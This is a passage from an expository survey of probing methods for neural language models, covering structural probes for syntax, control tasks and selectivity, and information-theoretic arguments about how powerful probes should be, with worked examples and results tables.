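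Linguists also disagree about which tree is correct. For "went to the store", the Universal Dependencies (UD) scheme links "went" to "store", while its variant Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) links "went" to "to". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a 2020 comparison in which structural probes on BERT and ELMo did better with UD than with SUD in most languages. In another study from that year, one linear map recovered tree distances from multilingual BERT in every language tested. The models' vectors evidently share some structure with these trees across languages, but how much depends on the annotation scheme.

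### The same map, trained as a parser

Researchers had been building parsers for decades, and Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned why a probe for trees should need a training method of its own. They kept the map $B$ and the distance $d_B$ but replaced the loss with that of an older parser, the structured perceptron:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in T} d_B(w_i,w_j)\;-\;\min_{T'}\sum_{(i,j)\in T'} d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

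Here $T$ is the correct tree and $T'$ can be any tree over the same words. The loss is zero when no tree has a smaller total than the correct one. In the example above, using squared distances, the correct tree has a total of 17 + 1 + 10 = 28 before the map, and the minimum spanning tree has a total of 17, so the loss is 11. After the map, both totals are 3 and the loss is zero. Further training on this sentence would not change the parser, but it would still adjust the structural probe to correct the distance between "They" and "a".

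Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the structural probe with the parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine.

Each method thus did better on the metric closer to its own loss. The parser only needs to separate near words from far ones, so its longer distances can be wrong without affecting the tree. Hall Maudslay and colleagues then turned each set of predictions into a tree and counted the links between words to get new distances. With these distances, the average difference in DSpr shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. They tentatively recommended UUAS, partly because researchers understand it better, and argued that anyone who introduces a new metric should justify it.

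Hewitt and Manning's claim concerns the geometry of the whole space, so DSpr on the original distances is the more relevant measure, and the parser's success does not count against the claim. But the comparison shows that the structural probe's UUAS is a poor estimate of how many links a linear map can recover. With no additional weights, a different loss recovered 11 more of every 100 links in English.

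A reviewer of the paper objected that if a probe is trained on trees, one can't ask whether it discovered them by itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances.

### A non-linear version

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason why models should encode syntax linearly. A neural probe would have had many more weights than the linear one, so they used kernels instead. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors that has the effect of a non-linear transformation without adding weights. Their most successful one, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, changes the squared distance to

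$$2-2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, this raised UUAS in all six languages they tested, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. DSpr rose in three languages and fell in three. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

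The higher UUAS does not support this conclusion. With $\sigma = 1$, linear squared distances of 1, 2 and 5 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.84. The formula shrinks the differences between distances but keeps their order, and a minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. A linear probe with the same map $B$ as the RBF probe would therefore produce the same trees, so the improvement must come from how training finds $B$.

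The likely cause is that the new squared distance can never exceed 2. Training therefore can't make distant words match their true distances in the tree, and it concentrates on pairs close together. White and colleagues mention this focus as a partial explanation for the contrast between UUAS and DSpr. The perceptron parser has a similar focus. Kernels that can change the order of the distances brought no consistent gain. A polynomial kernel improved UUAS in two languages and reduced it in four, and a sigmoid kernel reduced it in all six.

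White and colleagues also noted that the RBF kernel resembles the formula for BERT's attention weights, and suggested that BERT could use such distances to attend to syntactically close words. Their suggestion remains a hypothesis, because the resemblance holds only if all the transformed vectors have the same length, and because attention transforms the two words with different matrices.

### Sentences of nonsense words

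Words that are related in meaning are often also linked syntactically, so a probe might connect "ate" with "soup" because people eat soup. Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" shows that a sentence can be grammatical without such associations. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell applied this idea to probing in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021).

In 2021, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell trained probes on ordinary English sentences and tested them on "Jabberwocky sentences", named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. In these, invented words with suitable endings replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "They book a table" might become "They glorp a trabe". Each sentence kept the parse tree of the original, so a probe that relied on syntax alone should have done equally well on both.

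The models were the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a BERT variant with a different training procedure. With the perceptron parser as the probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined static word vectors with information about position.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe with DSpr and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. Between the two sets of sentences, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. The baseline scored the same on both sets, so BERT's own score fell by 0.041 and RoBERTa's by 0.057. GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the second set, just below the 0.584 of a simple chain.

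They concluded that researchers should not cite these probes as evidence about syntax, but they did not conclude that the models lack syntax. The fault may lie with the probes, which had learned from ordinary sentences and had no reason to ignore meaning. Training them on nonsense as well would have been a fairer test, but there weren't enough invented words. They thought that even near-perfect scores on nonsense sentences would not be enough evidence, because the probes ignore the direction and type of the links. That leaves 125 possible trees for a five-word sentence instead of more than a billion, and some of the 125 are much more common than others.

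The test may exaggerate the role of meaning, because replacing a real word with an invented one also removes grammatical information. English speakers know that "devour" needs an object and "sleep" does not, but they can't know whether an invented verb like "glorp" needs one. The models had also never learned the invented words and may have split them into pieces. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell represented each split word by the vector of its first piece, but the endings that mark a plural or a past tense come last. BERT can pass information about the ending to the first piece, but some of it may have been lost.

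### Large language models

Researchers continue to use the structural probe. *Derivational Probing* (2025), for example, combines it with the expected layer to track how syntactic structure builds up across layers. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of the probe itself in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained it on layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, along with an extended version, the polar probe, which predicts the direction and type of each link.

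Both probes found far more correct links than a chain or the models' raw distances, but they were biased towards nearby words. Diego-Simón and colleagues showed this with generated sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb. A distance of three words reduced accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree, and at depth 10 the probes did about as well as the raw distances.

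In "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb is not its subject, and such nouns often caused errors in the probes' output. These errors were more common when both nouns were singular or both were plural. The four hand-picked sentences in Hewitt's blog post were too few to reveal this problem. They had suggested that the probe keeps subject and verb together whatever comes between them, and Hewitt had left a systematic study for later.

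It is unclear whether the bias comes from the models or the probes. A probe trained on ordinary English text benefits a good deal from favouring short distances, since so many links join neighbouring words. The polar probe, which has to learn more about each link, lost accuracy more slowly as the distance grew.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether the probes do worse on words that the model predicts poorly. They found little or no effect, and suggested that the probes should do better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested links. This may be consistent with the Jabberwocky results, despite the apparent contradiction, because an unexpected word is still a real word whose grammar the model has learned. If improbable combinations of real words have little effect on the probes, the earlier drop may have had more to do with the unfamiliar words than with the missing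 meaning. A test on sentences like Chomsky's, which combine real words absurdly, could separate the two explanations.

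## Control tasks and selectivity, 2019

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the language model had stored. Zhang and Bowman had found signs of this with untrained networks, but nobody had measured how much a given probe could memorise from a trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on the same vectors with random labels to measure how many of those labels it could learn.

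The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* explains the problem by comparing the language model to a camera. A network can learn to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but this doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise them. Similarly, if a model's vectors preserve everything in a sentence, a complex enough probe with enough data can learn any task it could learn from the sentence itself.

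Suppose that a model's vectors separate determiners from all other words but do not distinguish nouns from verbs. If each vector also identifies its word, the probe can learn from the labelled data that "table" is usually a noun and "receive" a verb. Its score will then make it look as if the model distinguishes all three categories. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

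### One random label per word

To build a control task, the experimenter gives each word type (different word) one random label, which all its tokens (occurrences) keep whatever the context. For example, "We like the fish" and "We fish" together contain six tokens but only four types, and both tokens of "fish" get the same label. Hewitt and Liang drew the labels from the 45 real part-of-speech tags, in proportion to how often each tag occurs, so a common label is about equally easy to guess in the control task and in real part-of-speech tagging.

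| | We | like | the | fish | We | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | determiner | noun | pronoun | verb |
| Control label | verb | noun | noun | pronoun | verb | pronoun |

A language model can't have learned that "fish" goes with "pronoun", because the experimenter made up the pairing. The labels don't follow grammar either. "Like" in the first sentence and "fish" in the second are both verbs but have different control labels. The two tokens of "fish" share a label, although one is a noun and the other a verb. To solve the task, a probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise the label of every word type separately. It has no basis for predicting the labels of words that do not occur in the training data.

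Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the probing task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If the vectors contained only each word's identity, a probe could get all six control labels right but only five of the six real tags, because it would have to tag "fish" the same way twice. Selectivity would be 83.3 − 100 = −16.7. If the vectors contained only the part of speech, the probe could get all six real tags and five of the control labels right, for a selectivity of 16.7. It would do so well on the control labels only because most categories in this example contain a single word. In a real vocabulary, thousands of nouns have different random labels, so knowing that a word is a noun barely helps a probe guess its label.

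Hewitt and Liang built a second control task, for dependency head prediction, in which the probe picks each word's head from the words of the sentence. Each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules, which attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The task uses rules rather than fixed positions because sentences differ in length. If "book" has the last-word rule, its control head in "They book a table" is "table".

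### How much the usual probes can memorise

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on the Penn Treebank, using representations from ELMo's first LSTM layer. To predict tags, they compared a linear probe with MLPs that had one or two hidden layers (MLP-1 and MLP-2). To predict heads, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which computes a score $h_j^\top A h_i$ for every word $j$ that could be the head of word $i$, where $A$ is a learned matrix, and picks the word with the highest score.

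By default, the MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. A second set of probes used dropout, which sets a random share (here 40%) of the numbers to zero at each training step. For a third set, Hewitt and Liang picked restrictions by hand, looking for high selectivity without much loss of accuracy.

| Probe | Settings | Tags: accuracy | Control | Selectivity | Heads: accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
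|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / bilinear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP-1 | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP-2 | default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear / bilinear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP-1 | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP-2 | dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
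| Linear / bilinear | hand-picked | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP-1 | hand-picked | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP-2 | hand-picked | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 and the default MLP-2 one of 1.3 on heads, but in its results table these figures belong to the probes with dropout.)

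With default settings, MLP-1 is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe at tagging, but 21.6 points more accurate on the control task. Its small advantage in tagging may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Linear probes can memorise too, as the linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on the control task shows. That score is probably easier to reach than it sounds, because accuracy is measured over tokens and a few very common words make up a large share of any text.

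The default MLPs predict heads more accurately than the bilinear probe, by 3.3 and 4.9 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax trees, and that an MLP may be the better choice for such tasks despite its low selectivity. Selectivity is hard to compare between the two tasks because three rules are easier to memorise than 45 labels.

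The two probes also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", while the linear probe was better at recognising singular proper nouns. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined evidence that the word was plural with evidence that it was part of a name, although the company's name as a whole is singular. If so, a more powerful probe can represent the model less faithfully by combining information that the model keeps separate.

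### Which restrictions work

Reducing the number of hidden units was the most effective restriction for tagging. With 10 units instead of 1,000, MLP-1 lost 0.1 points on tagging but 12.2 on the control task. MLP probes with hundreds of units, common at the time, were evidently much larger than tagging required.

Hewitt and Liang also cut the training data from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and to 400, on the theory that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. This worked for tags but greatly reduced accuracy on heads. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked for both tasks, especially heads, but only at the right strength, which nobody can know in advance.

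Dropout was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of MLPs on tags. Stopping training early had little effect on tags, though it helped the MLPs on heads. These methods are meant to keep a classifier from doing much better on its training data than on new data. Memorising word types does not cause that gap, because a probe that has learned the control label of "fish" will also be right about "fish" in new sentences. This is probably why the methods had so little effect. Dropout did help the simpler probes, raising the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, well above the 7.9 of the hand-picked settings.

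### ELMo's two layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers again, along with an untrained LSTM run on ELMo's input vectors. The control scores below are their reported accuracies minus their reported selectivities.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Control | Selectivity | MLP-1: accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
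|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Both probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggested that accuracy is higher on layer 1 because it is closer to the input, which makes each word easier to identify. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part-of-speech tag, so layer 1 could give higher accuracy without representing parts of speech any better.

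The amount that a probe can memorise depends on the layer, so comparing layers with the same probe does not control for the probe's own abilities.

The comparison with the untrained network has the same problem, because similar accuracies can hide information about parts of speech that layer 2 gained in training. The MLP scores 97.1 on the untrained LSTM and 97.0 on layer 2, but its control score is 7.3 points lower on layer 2. It had less access to word identity there and still tagged almost equally well, so it probably relied on something that ELMo had learned.

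With the linear probe, layer 2 leads by 5.4 points in selectivity because its control score is 6.0 points lower, while its tagging accuracy is also 0.6 points lower. A layer that discards word identity becomes more selective without representing grammar any better, so the reversal does not show that layer 2 represents it better. The blog post acknowledges that the result "merely reopens the question".

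The reversal is also absent from one of the two comparisons on heads. With the bilinear probe, layer 1 has higher accuracy (89.7 against 84.5) and higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2), although the paper describes layer 2 as more selective with all probes. The 0.5-point gap in selectivity is too small to mean much, since the same probe's accuracy on layer 1 differed by 0.7 points between the earlier experiment (89.0) and this one (89.7) with the same settings.

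### Could have memorised, or did?

Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. Memorising is the only way to learn the control task, whereas in real tagging a general rule may be easier to learn than thousands of separate facts. Memorised tags alone also can't explain an accuracy of 97% on the Penn Treebank, because giving each word its most frequent tag gets only 89.9% right. A probe that reaches 97% must be getting something from the context. Selectivity does not show whether this is the word's part of speech, as computed by the model, or only traces of neighbouring words that the probe has learned to combine with the word's identity.

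*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task not only randomizes labels but also removes ambiguity. Each word always gets the same label, so "love" could be a noun or a verb but never both. The best possible solution is then a lookup table with no learned weights, and context is useless. In real tagging, context helps a probe, so the gap between the two scores partly reflects this difference between the tasks.

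Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's main table, the selectivity of ELMo's first layer on part-of-speech tagging ranges from 3.4 to 33.0 across probes, so it is not a property of the layer alone. They used selectivity to compare probes and to put accuracies in context, and did not set a threshold above which a probe counts as selective.

Finally, Belinkov points out that the method suits properties of words better than properties of sentences. Words recur, so a label the probe has memorised for "fish" is useful on the test data. Most sentences occur only once, so if each gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises helps with new sentences, and its control score will be close to chance however powerful it is. For sentences, Belinkov instead recommends control datasets, which change the language model's training data rather than the labels.

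### Random labels and random weights

Comparing a probe's scores on trained and untrained networks shows how much of the score depends on training, while a control task shows how much the probe can memorise from a given representation.

The two can contradict each other, as Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They replaced the probe with a prompt, placing a series of learned vectors before each sentence and repeating the word in question after it. GPT-2, with its weights fixed, then had to predict a symbol that stood for the word's tag. They compared this method with linear and MLP probes.

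| Method | Trained GPT-2: tags | Control | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2: tags | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods, but it ranks best when they are tested on an untrained network, because it learned almost nothing there. As a baseline, always guessing the most common tag gives 12.58% accuracy.

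Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe can learn a control task. If the control score depended on the probe alone, it should be about the same on any representation, yet it fell for all three methods when GPT-2 was untrained. No network can contain the random labels, but a probe can identify words more easily from some networks' vectors than from others'. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, however, the untrained LSTM gave higher control scores than the trained one, so training doesn't consistently make memorising easier or harder.

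Li and colleagues consider prompting the more trustworthy method because it learns so little from an untrained network. Its control score of 74.48 on the trained network weakens that argument. Prompting can evidently memorise a great deal when applied to a trained GPT-2, which is how researchers would use it.

### Controls in software and recent studies

Software soon made the method easier to use. Jumelet's *diagNNose* library (2020) can train control tasks alongside ordinary probes. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) introduced Probe-Ably, which creates control tasks automatically and plots accuracy and selectivity for probes of increasing complexity. They advise users to watch for the point where selectivity starts to fall while accuracy is still rising, because the probe is then powerful enough to fit random labels.

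Unless users supply their own control labels, Probe-Ably assigns a random label to each example rather than to each word type. This default is a weakness because the probe cannot memorise anything that would help on the test data, so selectivity amounts to accuracy minus chance. Ferreira and colleagues used Hewitt and Liang's labels, which avoid this problem, in their demonstration on part-of-speech tags.

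Studies from 2025 and 2026 still report selectivity, and some follow the original design closely. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives every word in its part-of-speech data one random tag. Li and Subramani assign control labels the same way and found that linear probes were on average more selective than MLPs, both for lexemes and for inflection. The MLPs were slightly more accurate on lexemes, so Hewitt and Liang's main result on ELMo seems to hold for much newer models. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) tests MLP probes on BERT and two versions of a small Llama model, and reports that control accuracy was much lower than real-task accuracy on all five tasks.

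Other researchers have adapted the idea to properties that don't belong to words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the states a model computes while reasoning step by step, to predict whether patching a state back into the model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore gives a single random label to all states at the same position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which leaves position as the only usable clue. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

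This adaptation works because many states share a position, just as many tokens share a word type. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) instead assigns a fixed random answer, from A to D, to each question in a test of image understanding. On questions the probe has not seen, the control score should be about 25% for any probe, so it can't rule out that a powerful probe has exploited recurring features of the questions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks trained on formal problems and shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. In its parity task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, compared with almost 100% for the real probes. This is a good check that the test is sound, but again it doesn't measure how much the probes could memorise.

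Some recent work omits such controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) criticises the research it re-examines for not adopting them, and adds two of its own, one with random labels and one with random directions in the model's vector space. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count the letters in a word, argues that control tasks don't apply to its experiments, partly because a single linear layer has very little capacity to memorise. That reason is not convincing by itself, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71.2% of the control labels.

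The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a standard baseline, but takes high selectivity to mean that the representation itself encodes the property. That inference calls for caution, since ELMo's second layer had higher selectivity only because word identity was harder to extract from it.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, cites control tasks but relies on a more direct test of whether a probe depends on particular words. His probes distinguish moral from immoral actions in pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone. He built the pairs in four ways, trained the probe on pairs built in three of those ways, and tested it on the fourth set, which shared almost none of the decisive words with them. The probe was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8%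 for a classifier that was given each sentence's words but not their order.

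## The dispute over how powerful a probe should be, 2020

Control tasks gave researchers a reason to prefer probes that memorise little, which usually meant linear ones. Within a year, Tiago Pimentel and five colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They added that even a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the language model. Most replies accepted the mathematics but questioned whether probing should measure the quantity that Pimentel and colleagues had chosen.

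### The case for simple probes

Simple probes address the concern that motivated control tasks, which is that a powerful classifier might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the vectors encode. A linear probe can do little more than detect a distinction that is already clear in the vectors. If it succeeds, the information is also in a form that a later layer could extract with a weighted sum.

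Other researchers thought that a probe's complexity hardly mattered. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which complex probes scored higher than simple ones but ranked the representations in the same order. The order can change under other measures, though, as it did for ELMo's two layers under selectivity. A probe with few layers also isn't necessarily simple, because, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, an MLP with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if it has enough units.

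### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

People often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation contains about a property. Pimentel and colleagues took this literally. If $T$ is a word's tag and $R$ its representation, the natural measure is their mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the representation. $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the representation and knows each tag's exact probability given it.

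Nobody knows these true probabilities, $p$, so the researcher trains a probe whose probabilities, $q$, approximate them. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct tag. It splits into two parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, and

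$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Suppose that half the words are nouns and half are verbs, so $H(T)$ is 1 bit, and that the representation fully determines which is which. The mutual information is then also 1 bit. A weak probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.32 bits, so it estimates the mutual information at 0.68 bits. A better probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.95 raises the estimate to 0.93 bits, which is still too low but closer to the true value. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, there is therefore no reason to limit the probe's power.

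Because the bound concerns unseen data, a probe that has merely memorised its training sentences gets a low estimate. A probe that has learned that "table" is usually a noun does well on new sentences, but only because the vector identifies the word, which is itself information about the word's tag. Pimentel and colleagues therefore called it a "false dichotomy" to ask whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has learned the task. They also asked why memorising should count against a probe, given that people memorise words when they learn a language.

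They had a less convincing answer to Hewitt and Liang's observation that an MLP mistook "Systems" in a company's name for a plural proper noun. They replied that more accurate probes misrepresent the model less often overall, but the MLP in that experiment was hardly more accurate at tagging than the linear probe.

### The sentence already contains the syntax

The same definition has an uncomfortable consequence. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, so the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio had applied to the layers of image networks, gives

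$$I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \le I(T;S)$$

Suppose also that no two sentences ever get the same vectors. Then there is a function $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$ that recovers the sentence from its vectors, and the inequality applies to this function as well:

$$I(T;S) = I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) \le I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$$

BERT's vectors must contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and we know this without training a probe.

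Pimentel and colleagues justified the assumption by arguing that sentences are countably infinite while the possible vectors are uncountable, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share a vector. This holds even if the vectors are drawn at random, so a BERT with random weights would preserve as much information as the trained one. By this argument, comparing contextual layers is also pointless, since a perfect probe would score the same on all of them.

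In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved the assumption for Transformers that predict each word from the words before it, as GPT-2 does. If such a model starts with random weights and is trained by ordinary gradient descent, the probability that two different texts get the same vector at their last word is zero. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no such pair. The proof does not cover BERT, and it requires smooth activation functions and weights that have not been rounded to a small set of values. In these models, a word's vector also depends only on the text up to that word, so the vector for "book" in "They book a table" can't contain the rest of the sentence.

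Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the input text from the vectors. Their algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs the text one word at a time, trying words from the vocabulary until the model produces the target vector. This requires a copy of the model and a search at every position, whereas a weighted sum requires neither. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies another way of reconstructing the text, argues that the only difficulty is computing the answer efficiently, since only one text matches the vectors.

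Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the representation. Its score would measure how far a sentence determines the tags of its words. Probing can then measure only how easily one can extract the information. They urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously but did not attempt it themselves.

### How much BERT adds to a word's identity

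They did propose a replacement for control tasks. A control function $c$ leaves the labels alone and instead removes something from the representation. The information gain is what the full representation provides beyond the reduced one:

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

The control functions remove context by replacing a word's BERT vector with one that is the same wherever the word appears. In principle, this works because the word can be recovered from its BERT vector. One version took the replacement vectors from fastText, and the other started with random vectors and trained them along with the probe. In practice, the researchers trained separate probes on the BERT vectors and the replacements, then subtracted the probes' cross-entropies to estimate how much more information the BERT vectors held.

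Following their own advice, they trained 50 deep MLPs with randomly chosen settings for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. They probed multilingual BERT for parts of speech and for the type of link between a word and its head. The table gives the remaining uncertainty in bits and BERT's gain over fastText as a percentage of $H(T)$.

| Language | Tags: random vectors | fastText | BERT | Gain (%) | Links: random vectors | fastText | BERT | Gain (%) |
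|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −2.0 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3.1 |
| Czech | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 4.1 |
| English | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 12.2 |
| Finnish | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −2.0 | 1.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 2.2 |
| Indonesian | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.8 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 8.6 |
| Korean | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 8.8 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 8.7 |
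| Marathi | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 4.4 | 2.26 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 6.5 |
| Tamil | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −3.5 | 2.44 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.1 | 1.85 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 6.2 |
| Turkish | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −4.2 | 2.01 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.2 |
| Urdu | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.8 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 8.0 |

BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues took this to mean that most words are unambiguous and that tagging is a poor test of what a model knows about syntax. BERT did better on links in every language, but they considered the gains, at most 12%, modest. That percentage depends on the denominator. In English, BERT removed more than half of the 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the link that remained with fastText.

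The negative gains are impossible in theory, because removing the context can't add information. Pimentel and colleagues attributed them to the difficulty of learning from limited data. The amount of data cannot be the only reason, since the gain was positive in Marathi with 2,997 training words and negative in Finnish with 162,584. The fastText vectors were also specific to each language, while a single BERT model covered all eleven languages.

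Comparing the two controls shows a more basic problem. A fastText vector can't contain more information than the identity of its word, so with perfect probes the random vectors would do at least as well. Yet fastText left less uncertainty in every language, and in Tamil the difference on tags was 1.10 bits, ten times the gap between fastText and BERT. Mutual information doesn't depend on how easily a probe can learn from the vectors, but these estimates evidently depend on it a great deal.

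### Are the two kinds of control equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy with the same mathematics. They rearranged the cross-entropy as

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$H(T)$ is fixed, so a low cross-entropy can come from a representation with a lot of information about $T$ or from a probe that has learned the task well. For example, if $H(T)$ is 3 bits, a representation with 2.8 bits of information and a probe that is off by 0.3 bits give a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits. A representation with 2.6 bits and a probe that is off by 0.1 bits give the same cross-entropy, so the score alone doesn't show which representation has more information.

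This rearrangement is consistent with the view of Pimentel and colleagues, who also wanted the KL term to be as small as possible. If no representation loses information, as in their other result, $I(T;R)$ is the same for all contextual layers and models of the same kind. Any difference between the scores of these layers and models must then come from the KL term, that is, from how well the probe learned the task.

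Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. Both methods subtract the probe's cross-entropy from that of a control, so each estimate is off by the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control, plus a constant for control tasks. The error is small if the probe fits the real task and the control equally well.

The argument depends on measuring selectivity by cross-entropy, whereas Hewitt and Liang used accuracy. It also assumes that the KL terms for the real task cancel out when the probes have the same settings. The last step requires perfect randomness, meaning that the random labels and the control function's output are both independent of the representation. The original controls don't meet this condition, because a probe can learn Hewitt and Liang's labels from the representation, and Pimentel and colleagues'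 fixed vectors preserve the word's identity.

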